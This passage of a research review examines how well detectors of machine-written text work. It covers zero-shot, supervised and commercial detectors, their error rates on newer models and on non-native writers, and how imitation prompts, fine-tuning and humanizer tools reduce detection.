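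The researchers tried one fix for zero-shot detectors and one for supervised detectors. The zero-shot fix scores text with a pruned model, made by removing parts of a larger one, in the hope that pruning keeps the features that related models share. They replaced Llama 2 7B with a pruned version, Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, and ran Fast-DetectGPT on text from other models derived from Llama 2. Its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.89 on text from pruned models but fell from 0.935 to 0.915 on text from fine-tuned ones. The pruned models that generated the text were also Sheared-LLaMA models, so the gain probably came from their closer match to the scoring model. The test did not include the Claude and GPT-4o updates that had reduced detection accuracy.

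The repair for supervised detectors is to add text from the earliest version of a model family to the training data. Yu and colleagues did this with Text Fluoroscopy, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal representations. Its AUROC rose by about 5 points on later versions of GPT-4, but only by about 1 point on later versions of GPT-4o and by 0.2 and 1.8 points on the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

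### Binoculars on OpenAI and Anthropic models

David ran Binoculars on text from the same eight models he used for his RoBERTa classifiers. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% for the OpenAI models, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Kind of writing | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 62% (0.99) | 0% (0.88) | 0% (0.93) | 0% (0.80) |
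| News | 41% (0.99) | 1% (0.97) | 9% (0.85) | 11% (0.95) |
| Creative | 99% (0.99) | 40% (0.98) | 27% (0.91) | 30% (0.97) |

Binoculars caught none of the academic text by the three newer models, despite its fairly high AUROC, because the most predictable 1% of human texts scored as more machine-like than practically all of the machine texts. The problem was worst on academic text, possibly because scientific prose is formulaic. Some of the human abstracts may also have been in Falcon's training data, which would make them look even more predictable.

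The exact zeros for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are uncertain. David had at most about 330 human texts of each kind for GPT-4.1 and 400 for o4-mini, so at most three or four of them determined the threshold. The GPT-4o result is more certain because he had about 2,000.

For Anthropic's models, the TPR on academic text fell from 49% for Claude 3 Opus to 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On stories it fell from 94% to 62% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then recovered to 81% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

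Other tests at a low FPR also give very uneven results. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* tested seven detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and found TPRs as low as 0% at an FPR of 1% in some settings. In *NormDetect* (2026), which covers web text, Fast-DetectGPT caught 60% of machine texts and flagged only 21 of 7,521 human documents, or 0.28%. This result is impressive, although the FPR was 2.8 times the rate the threshold was set for.

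### Is newer text more like human writing?

When David trained a supervised classifier on a model's own text, it caught between 97% and 100% of that model's texts in all 12 cases in the table. On academic writing, it caught 99% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for each of the newer models, so the newer models' academic writing is very different from people's, even in short passages. David suggests that Binoculars fails because newer models' text is statistically closer to human writing. If that were true of the text as a whole, his classifiers should have struggled too.

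Comparing the classifiers with Binoculars is unfair because only the classifiers were trained on each model's text, but that advantage does not weaken the evidence about separability.

A narrower version of David's explanation could still be right. Text from newer models may have become more like human writing in one respect, how predictable it is to Falcon. The fall in AUROC on academic text, from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.80 for o4-mini, is consistent with this.

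However, text can also become harder for the scoring model to predict without becoming more human. In some tests the AUROC fell below 0.5, the level it would approach if new models merely became as predictable as human writers. On social media posts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.75 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.39 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Dai and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.38 on news articles by DeepSeek-R1. In these cases the machine text was usually less predictable to the scoring model than the human text, as in the example of the gulls. A detector could flag unusually low scores as well as high ones, but this would add false positives, and its operators would not know in advance whether a new model's text would score above or below human writing.

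David also mentions that GPT-3.5 may resemble Falcon more than newer models do, which would make the old results unusually good. Rerunning Binoculars with a newer pair of models could test this. If the TPR recovered, the mismatch with Falcon would be the more likely cause. David says he ran it with several newer models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but his tables do not give separate results for them.

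### Scoring models trained for detection

Some researchers keep the curvature score but train the scoring model to separate human from machine text. This training is supervised, but a few hundred labelled pairs are enough.

ImBD, short for Imitate Before Detect, trains the scoring model with DPO. The training data consist of 500 human texts, each paired with a version that GPT-3.5 Turbo had polished. The machine version takes the place of the preferred answer, and the loss for each pair is

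−log S(β log[f(m)/f₀(m)] − β log[f(h)/f₀(h)])

Here m is the machine version and h the human original. The scoring model assigns them the probabilities f(m) and f(h), and f₀ is the same model before training. The function S converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference, and β again sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training makes GPT-3.5's wording more probable relative to the human wording. The detector then computes the Fast-DetectGPT score with the trained model.

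Fu and colleagues argue that the penalty is counterproductive because a scoring model used only for detection doesn't need to remain a good language model. Their detector, DetectAnyLLM, drops the penalty and trains directly on the detection score. The loss for each pair is |d(h)| + |100 − d(m)|, which pushes the score of human text, d(h), towards 0 and that of machine text, d(m), towards 100. This is not preference tuning in the usual sense, since the training no longer compares the probabilities of two texts.

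Both detectors were trained on the same 500 pairs, with GPT-Neo as the scoring model, and tested on text from the 17 newer models. The table gives the AUROC, with the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate in brackets.

| Task given to the 17 models | Fast-DetectGPT | ImBD | DetectAnyLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an article from its opening | 0.78 (43%) | 0.86 (41%) | 0.95 (78%) |
| Polish a human text | 0.57 (12%) | 0.79 (27%) | 0.93 (78%) |
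| Paraphrase a human text | 0.55 (10%) | 0.78 (29%) | 0.92 (78%) |

Training helped most on polished and paraphrased text, where Fast-DetectGPT did little better than chance. On newly written articles, ImBD had a higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT but caught slightly fewer texts at the 5% threshold.

What DetectAnyLLM learned from GPT-3.5 also carried over better to other models. On polished text, the gap between the average scores of machine and human texts was 40 in the training data and 34 for the newer models, so 85% of it remained. ImBD's gap shrank from 17.6 to 7.4, so 42% remained. Fu and colleagues also found that ImBD did worse as they increased β, which supports their argument about the penalty. But their comparison used a β of 0.05, the lowest value they tried, so ImBD might improve with an even weaker penalty.

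The age of the scoring model also seems to matter. Fu and colleagues trained three scoring models for DetectAnyLLM and tested them on paraphrased text. Qwen2 0.5B, from 2024, had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for GPT-Neo and 0.89 for GPT-J, which are several times larger but date from 2021.

HLPD (Human Language Preference Detection) trains the scoring model to prefer the human version in each pair, the reverse of ImBD. Dai and colleagues reason that each language model has its own style, while human writing is a more stable target. After this training, human text tends to get the higher curvature score, so the detector flags low scores instead of high ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo again wrote all the machine versions. The table gives AUROCs on news articles written by four later models.

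| | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ImBD | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| HLPD | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

It isn't clear that HLPD learns human style in general. Its loss depends on the difference between the probabilities of the human and machine versions, so making GPT-3.5's habits less probable reduces the loss just as well as making human wording more probable. Some of HLPD's lead over ImBD also comes from a modified loss. When Dai and colleagues made the same modifications to ImBD, its average AUROC on text that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had revised under elaborate instructions rose from 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.94 for HLPD. The direction of training therefore seems to matter too, at least on these texts.

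The gains extend to models released up to two years after GPT-3.5. Yu and colleagues also provide independent evidence for ImBD. In their tests, ImBD's average AUROC on GPT-4 Turbo was 0.85, compared with 0.76 for Fast-DetectGPT. On the models they compared with Claude 3 Haiku, ImBD's generalisation score was −4, compared with −13 for Fast-DetectGPT.

These tests do not show that the detectors would be usable at a strict threshold, because most of the results are AUROCs and DetectAnyLLM's TPR of 78% is at an FPR of 5%. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, so the tests also do not show how well the detectors work on later models.

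## What authorship attribution learned about topic and genre

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding which of several people wrote a text. Features that seem to capture a writer's style often capture the text's topic or genre. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey since extended to cover work from 2026, gives the example of a writer whose known texts are all about the theatre. The letter pair "th" is unusually common in them, so a program that counts letter pairs will favour this writer for any text about theatre or theory.

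Detectors face the same problem. If researchers test a detector on a new model and a new kind of text at once, they may blame the model for errors caused by the new kind of text.

### Separating topic from style

Even features that seem unrelated to topic can vary with it. Wang describes a study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek newspaper writers. Which of the two wrote longer sentences depended on whether they were writing about culture or politics. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that did not vary with topic, a classifier could no longer tell the topics apart, but it still identified the author 93% of the time, compared with 96% before. So these writers had styles that held across topics, but the researchers had to choose features carefully to isolate them.

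Stamatatos (2013), in *On the Robustness of Authorship Attribution Based on Character N-gram Features*, trained classifiers on politics articles by 13 *Guardian* writers, with at most ten articles per writer. Some classifiers counted words and others counted character 3-grams, which are runs of three characters ("style" contains "sty", "tyl" and "yle"). On other politics articles, the best 3-gram classifiers identified every author. Accuracy was lower on articles about society, world affairs and the UK, and the best result on book reviews was lower still. The 3-grams did better than words throughout.

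Stamatatos also varied the number of 3-grams used as features, starting with the most frequent. On politics texts, adding rarer 3-grams generally helped. On society texts, the topic least like politics, accuracy peaked at about 3,500 features and then dropped significantly, because rare 3-grams mostly reflect the subject. A developer who tested only on politics would therefore have kept features that lower accuracy on other topics.

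Accuracy alone can't show whether topic caused an error. In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) designed a test that better indicates whether it did. They divided 12 *Guardian* writers into two groups of six. The first group's training articles were all on one topic and the second group's were all on another. For testing, they swapped the topics. A classifier that relies on topic will tend to choose an author from the wrong group, because that group covered the topic in training.

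| Features | Correct | Wrong author, same group | Wrong author, other group | Share of errors in other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 hand-chosen style measures | 63% | 16% | 21% | 57% |
| Style measures and part-of-speech sequences | 80% | 8% | 12% | 59% |
| Character n-grams | 70% | 7% | 23% | 77% |
| Word n-grams | 63% | 8% | 30% | 79% |
| RoBERTa, with one language model per author | 58% | 7% | 35% | 83% |

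For any article, five of the 11 wrong authors are in the same group and six are in the other, so errors unrelated to topic would fall in the other group about 55% of the time. The style measures come close to this rate. They make many errors, but mostly because they capture style incompletely. RoBERTa's errors fall in the other group far more often, which suggests that it relied heavily on topic. Many detectors also start from RoBERTa, but their developers train it differently, so the result may not apply to them.

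Two methods can also be equally accurate for different reasons. On an ordinary test with new topics, a classifier that used part-of-speech sequences scored 71.0% and one based on BERT scored 71.1%. In the topic confusion task, the part-of-speech classifier chose an author from the wrong group for 17% of articles, and the BERT classifier did so for 40%.

### Training and testing with the topic held constant

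Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, used conversations to control for topic when training an encoder. Each training example has two comments by one author, taken from different conversations, and a third by someone else, taken from the same conversation as the first. The encoder has to learn that the first two share an author, even though the first and third are more likely to share a topic.

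Wang reports that an encoder trained without this control depended on topic. Its AUROC for judging whether two Reddit comments had the same author was 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. The control helped, but content still had a strong influence. When a text matched one alternative in style and another in content, the encoder trained with the control chose the style match 42% of the time, up from 24% without it. Random choice would give 50%.

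A cross-topic test can also vary the topic less than its name suggests. From 2018 to 2021, the PAN text-analysis competitions used fan fiction and treated each fandom (the book or series that the stories build on) as a separate domain. The best system reached an AUROC of 0.99 on authors and fandoms absent from its training data. But pairs of texts by the same author were also more similar in topic than pairs by different authors. A later model that used only content words reached 0.96 on a PAN benchmark labelled "cross-topic". Content words also reflect an author's choice between synonyms, so topic may not explain all of that score.

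Results were much worse in 2023, when PAN paired different kinds of text. One system scored 0.89 on pairs of essays and emails but 0.54 on pairs of interviews and emails, and overlap between the training and test data had raised the first score. PAN then replaced the task with others, including detecting machine text. In 2025, only 7 of the 20 detection systems beat a simple baseline that used weighted word counts.

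### Attribution across genres

A change of genre can reduce the accuracy of authorship attribution more than a change of topic. In a 2009 experiment by Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues, 21 students each wrote on six topics in each of six genres. A classifier trained on five topics identified who wrote texts on the sixth topic 94% of the time. A classifier trained on five genres was right 82% of the time on the sixth genre.

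Recent work uses harder tests. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) uses texts that recruited authors wrote in several genres for HIATUS, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. A system is given one text and must find others by the same author in a large collection, and the correct matches are always in a different genre from the given text.

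AuthBench, a 2026 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, covers about 154,000 authors, ten languages and 66 genres. Wang reports that the best of 50 systems placed the true author among its first five guesses for only 26% of texts. The number of candidates and the range of languages also make the task hard, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of genre. Still, the near-perfect results on fan fiction do not mean that attribution works in general.

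### How far a language model resembles an author

Like a human author, a tuned model writes differently in different genres, and its style also changes from one release to the next. People's styles usually change more slowly. On a German benchmark that Wang cites, a measure of accuracy in recognising the same author fell from 0.90 for texts written within a year of each other to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. David's GPT-3.5 detector caught 97% of that model's texts but 22% of those by o4-mini, which OpenAI released only two years later. The comparison is rough because the measures differ.

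The analogy also fails because any of a model's millions of users can change its style with an instruction. They can ask it to avoid em dashes, as Freeburg did, or to imitate a named author. Even a single release therefore lacks the fixed style that a person might have.

People choose their own subjects, so in most authorship collections some topics are associated with particular authors. A model can write on any subject, so detector developers can match its topics to those of the human texts, which prevents topic alone from separating the two classes in training. But the detector may still learn differences that hold only for the kinds of text it was trained on, and people writing in another genre may have habits that it has been trained to classify as machine-written.

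### Detectors on new domains and new models

*DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well detectors transfer across kinds of text and across models. The researchers used scientific abstracts, news, stories and online reviews, with machine versions by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. Many texts also had alterations such as paraphrases or spelling mistakes. They trained RoBERTa either on one kind of text by all four models, so that only the kind of text changed between training and testing, or on all four kinds by one model, so that only the model changed.

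Each classifier had an F1 score of at least 99 out of 100 on the domain or model it was trained on. The table shows its scores on the other three.

| Trained on | Average F1 on the other three | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 75 | 71–78 |
| News | 69 | 67–72 |
| Stories | 82 | 73–94 |
| Reviews | 84 | 83–85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 63–95 |
| PaLM 2 | 97 | 93–99 |
| Claude Instant | 90 | 84–97 |
| Llama 2 | 93 | 88–99 |

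A detector that flags everything scores 67 if half the test texts are human, so the classifier trained on news was barely useful on other kinds of text. On average, changing the domain lowered scores more than changing the model did. But the classifier trained on GPT-3.5 scored only 63 on Claude's texts, while the one trained on Claude scored 97 on GPT-3.5's. David found a similar asymmetry between OpenAI's models.

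Even for a zero-shot detector, it can matter which model's texts are used to set the threshold. When Wu and colleagues fitted Fast-DetectGPT's threshold to Claude's texts, the detector's F1 was close to zero on all four models. Its AUROC on Claude's texts was 0.30, so evidently no useful threshold existed.

Later work also finds large differences between models. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026), detectors trained on six groups of models and tested on a seventh were between 60% and 98% accurate, depending on which group was left out.

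### A crossed design

Wu and colleagues changed the domain or the model, but not both. A crossed design tests all four combinations of old and new domain with old and new model. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report such a test in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. They trained RoBERTa on student theses and paper abstracts, with machine text from four model families, to classify texts as human, machine or mixed. The new domain was essays for IELTS, an English proficiency test, and the new models came from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families.

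| Accuracy | Familiar models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Theses and abstracts | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| IELTS essays | 72.7% | 67.7% |

A researcher who tested only new models on the new essays would see accuracy fall by 26 points and might conclude that the detector can't handle new models. The other two results suggest otherwise. The loss can be split as follows:

A(old, old) − A(new, new) = D + M + I

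Accuracy falls by 21 points when only the domain changes and by 1 point when only the model changes. When both change, it falls by 4 points more than those two losses combined. The 1-point loss is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the extra 4 points are only about twice that variation, so the domain is the only clear cause.

After some further training on labelled examples from the new domain, accuracy on the essays rose to 91.5% for familiar models and 88.2% for new ones. As with new models, much of the loss came from poor transfer.

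New releases may still make detectors less accurate, even though M is small. The new models in this test came from other families and were not successors to the ones in the training data. The detector had also learned from four families, and accuracy is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. In David's tests, the kinds of writing stayed the same, so the fall from 97% to 22% came from the change of model. A crossed test for preference tuning would use successive releases or, better, copies of one model before and after tuning.

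### Wrongful flags and missed texts

New domains and new models also tend to cause different errors. With a fixed threshold, a new model can change only the true positive rate (TPR), while a new domain can also change the false positive rate (FPR) because it includes new human texts.

Shen and colleagues found that a detector can mistake most human texts for machine-written ones when it wasn't trained on that kind of text. They trained RoBERTa on nine of the ten kinds of text in MAGE, a large public dataset, and tested it on the tenth, using output from the same 27 models in training and testing. They repeated this with each kind held out in turn. Overall, the detector gave 60% of the human texts from unseen domains a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Nearly all of its highly confident errors were on human texts.

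The average AUROC was still 0.93 because most machine texts scored even higher than the human texts. With a new threshold for each domain that allowed a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 59% of machine texts, compared with 80% on familiar domains. Setting such a threshold requires human texts from the new domain. An operator who kept a threshold of 0.95 would have wrongly flagged more than half of the human writers.

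Baidya and colleagues found a similar change when they tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers on a second collection of questions. RoBERTa's average score for human answers rose from 0.08 to 0.48. A DeBERTa classifier had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.61 on the second collection for each of five new models. Yet 69% of the question–answer pairs in the first collection came from the same Reddit forum as the second, so differences in how researchers collected or cleaned the texts may matter as much as genre.

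A crossed test should therefore report the TPR for all four combinations and the FPR for each domain, using a threshold fixed in advance on the old domain. A single accuracy figure would combine wrongful flags with missed texts.

More varied training data can help. Wang cites a study of human authors by Sapkota and colleagues in which training on several topics instead of one raised accuracy on a new topic from 19% to 26%, with the same number of documents per author. But when Shen and colleagues combined several datasets, their detectors were still far less accurate on a dataset left out of training than on familiar ones. The researchers had more success adapting the detector with ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain. Combining the adapted detector with the original one raised the true positive rate from 59% to 69% at a false positive rate of 1%.

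### Detectors built on style representations

Some researchers detect machine-written text using a network trained to recognise human authors. The network converts each text into a list of numbers, called a style representation, so that texts by the same person have more similar representations than texts by different people. The method in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) needs only a few examples of a new model's writing. It flags a suspect text if the text's representation is similar enough to those of the examples. The researchers expect features that distinguish people to also distinguish models that the network has never seen.

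Style representations can still capture content along with style. On a benchmark that Wang reviews, no representation did well at both finding texts by the same author and staying independent of content. LUAR, a widely used representation, was best at finding texts by the same author, with a score of 78 out of 100, but scored only 0.11 out of 1 for independence from content. A representation trained with same-conversation examples scored 0.32 for independence but only 46 for finding authors.

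*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) tries to separate style from meaning without author or style labels. A language model first paraphrases a human text, and a network then learns to reconstruct the original. A fixed encoder supplies the meaning, so the style encoder should learn only what the meaning does not determine.

Wang reports promising results for this method on language models absent from its training data. Given a few original and paraphrased examples from each model, the detector achieved an AUROC, restricted to false positive rates up to 1%, above 0.90 even when 80% of the test documents were paraphrased. The method was slightly worse than LUAR at recognising human authors, with an ordinary AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.78.

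These detectors still need examples from each new model, ideally from varied prompts, though far fewer than the 400 machine texts per kind of writing that David used for o4-mini.

Another approach is to ignore wording as far as possible. In a 2026 study by Kikteva and colleagues, which Wang also reviews, a classifier represented each essay as a graph of its arguments and identified which language model wrote it. On essays by unseen versions of the models, it was 19 percentage points more accurate than text-based methods. On ordinary, unaltered essays, its accuracy was 66% to 81%, compared with 90% for text-based methods.

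## How commercial detectors have fared in use

Schools, publishers and conferences tend to use commercial detectors, which their developers retrain repeatedly. These services have improved greatly since OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023. The best now catch nearly all text that a chatbot writes in response to an ordinary request, and they rarely flag human writing from before ChatGPT. They do much worse when someone has deliberately changed the model's style, and their false positive rate (FPR) on recent human writing is hard to measure.

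### Error rates in 2025

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence in favour of commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts, résumés and reviews. They then had four models that were current in spring 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write passages on the same topics at similar lengths. They ran three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector for GPT-2.

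A score of 0.8 can mean different things in different detectors, so the researchers also compared the detectors under a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate an institution will accept. For each detector, they chose a threshold that kept the rate within the cap, then counted the machine-written texts it missed. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Detector | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | Missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Missed with a 0.5% cap | Missed with a 1% cap |
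|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 1–23% | 0.4–14% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

Pangram was the only detector that worked well under the stricter cap on false positives. GPTZero's 100% miss rate overstates its weakness, because it gives almost every text a score near 0 or 1, and about 14 human texts scored near 1. A threshold high enough to pass enough of those human texts would also pass all the machine texts.

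Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts at a threshold of 0.5, even though it almost always scored them higher than human texts. On novel excerpts, its AUROC for this model was 0.9999, although the machine excerpts scored only about 0.42 higher than the human ones on average. With a threshold of 0.003 for novels, it missed 0.2% of Opus 4's excerpts and wrongly flagged 0.25% of the human ones.

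The figures under the caps are somewhat optimistic because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same texts they used for testing. They also report results for a cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 texts are too few to test a cap that low, since a single false positive would be a rate of 0.05%. Pangram produced no false positives at a threshold of 0.5, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

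Error rates were higher on texts under 50 words. Pangram flagged 2.5% of very short human-written restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged 3.3%. Pangram no longer classifies texts this short.

### Imitating an author with a prompt

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, which 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had written before 2022. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each author and asked for a new piece in the same style. They then gave each model a basic prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, without mentioning the author.

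| Detector | Human texts flagged | Basic prompt, missed | Imitation, missed | Scientific imitation, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

All three detectors caught nearly every text from the basic prompt but missed many more of the imitations, especially in scientific writing. Originality.ai missed 39% of GPT-5.5's scientific imitations, and Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's. Each figure comes from only 33 texts, so the 39% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 56%. Epoch AI also counted a text as missed if Pangram or GPTZero labeled it "Mixed". Counting those texts as detected would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

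The detectors still caught most imitations, probably because a model asked to match a style keeps many of its own habits, as Reinhart and colleagues found. Scientific prose is already dense and full of nouns, so fewer of a model's habits may stand out in it.

Originality.ai's false positives were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 human-written passages. Each author contributed five passages, so a few unusual writers could account for many of the 16.

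### Training a model on an author's books

Further training can hide a model's style much better than a prompt can. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked writers from leading creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task, with instructions and examples. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

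Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%, respectively. Neither flagged any human excerpts. Readers with creative writing training strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from prompted models, but preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to the human ones.

Fine-tuning can undo the effects of preference tuning because it trains the model to predict an author's text and includes no reward for the style that raters liked. Suppose preference tuning has raised a phrase from 1% of passages to 36%, as in the earlier example, but the author uses it in only 1%. If we treat the phrase as a single choice in each passage, the average training loss from that choice is

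−(0.01 × log 0.36 + 0.99 × log 0.64) ≈ 0.45

If the model uses the phrase in 1% of passages, the loss is about 0.06. Fine-tuning therefore moves the model's use of the phrase back towards the author's rate, and does the same for sentence length, clichés and any other habit that differs from the author's. The model can lose much of the style that detectors recognise and still follow requests.

The results fit this explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the density of clichés explained part of the link between high detection scores and expert readers' dislike of the prompted excerpts, but it no longer did so after fine-tuning. Anand and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero also rarely flag text from base models, so a fine-tuned model may escape them just by writing more like a base model, without becoming indistinguishable from the author. Nobody in this experiment trained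 a detector on the fine-tuned models' text, so the 3% detection rate shows that existing detectors transfer poorly to that text, but not how well a detector trained on it could separate it from human writing.

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of only $81, although turning the output into a coherent novel would take further human work.

"Humanizers", tools that rewrite machine text to avoid detection, have had very uneven success. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram missed at most 5% of texts rewritten with StealthGPT in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, depending on the genre. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, on scientific abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had written or revised, and both detectors missed more than 96% of them.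 *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026), a FICS Research notice about a University of Florida study, reports that a simple change to the language model made commercial detectors nearly useless.

### Keeping up with new models

Vendors can't simply retrain on the texts customers submit because, as Ren and colleagues point out, they don't know who wrote them. They have to generate labelled examples with each new model, as Pangram's developers do with their synthetic mirrors. They then release the retrained detector as a new version, and tests published in 2026 cover Pangram 3.2, 3.3.2 and 4.1. Epoch AI notes that vendors can also update a detector without announcing it. A published error rate therefore applies only to the version tested, and the same essay may get a different verdict a month later.

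Until the vendor retrains, a detector's performance on a new model depends on how well what it learned from older models transfers. This may explain why Pangram at first missed most of GPT-5.4's abstracts. Originality.ai reports better results for its own detectors. In *AI Studies*, the company describes testing them on GPT-5.6 as soon as the model came out, before training on any of its text. Three of the detectors caught 97% or 98% of texts by GPT-5.6 Terra, one version of the model. In September 2026, the company reported catching all 1,000 texts by GPT-6 Luna and 999 of 1,000 by GPT-6 Sol. The company chose the prompts itself. The GPT-6 tests also contained only machine text, as *AI Studies* acknowledges, so they could not measure false positives.

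Independent tests support the claim that current detectors handle plain chatbot text well. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither detector made an error. But the human texts came from the RAID dataset, which Pangram's developers have used in training, and 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 1%.

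The largest recent test is by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They collected documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1 flagged 97% of the fully machine-written texts and none of the 9,687 English texts written by people. One of the researchers works at Pangram, and the company may have trained its detectors on some of the public texts.

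Desai and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to judge whether a person or a machine had written each text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the machine texts and flagged one of the 9,687 human texts, matching Pangram without special training as a detector. This ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate at judging who wrote the prose, while Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate.

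Language models could help to detect text from a new model before commercial detectors are updated, because new language models appear often and may already be able to recognise text from recent ones. When Desai and colleagues tested language models on 200 stories written after their training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction. The test included stories by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in the second half of 2026. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so the newest models from these companies still write in recognisable ways.

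Evidence on how Pangram handles the models of late 2026 is weaker. Desai and colleagues also used 1,000 news articles published after all the tested models were released, but they judged the language models against Pangram's verdicts. They found 93% to 98% agreement, but any errors that Pangram and the language models share would count as agreement.

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias against non-native writers comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts, they ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After a language model revised the essays, the average fell to 11.6%.

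Detectors at that time often relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a scoring model to predict. Writers with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose common words, which are easier to predict, so their essays can look machine-written. A richer vocabulary makes the text less predictable, which would explain why machine help made the essays look more human.

A much larger study suggests that the problem varies greatly between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and after editing by a native speaker. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On documents from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate was 93% for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, and close to zero for Binoculars and DivEye.

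These figures alone do not show bias against non-native writers, because the study had no native writers for comparison. Academic prose or poorly chosen thresholds could also raise the FPR. Comparing texts before and after editing is a better test, because editing makes the English more native while leaving the content largely the same. Editing lowered the FPR of MAGE, a supervised detector, from 17% to 8%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%.

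Park and colleagues tested only publicly available detectors, so their results do not apply directly to Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai. The rates from 2023 do not apply directly either, because the leading detectors have changed so much since then. Jabarian and Imas found low false positive rates, as did Epoch AI, but these may not hold for non-native writers because neither test reported separate results for them. A current test should do so, preferably with essays written under supervision.

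The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. Pangram and Originality.ai recognised all the human texts, while some other detectors failed on every one. The risk to writers therefore varies greatly between detectors.

### Human text edited with a model

Many people write a draft and ask a model to improve it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reviews of scientific papers from 2017 or earlier. The researchers had language models correct the grammar and improve the flow of human reviews without changing the content, and also write complete reviews.

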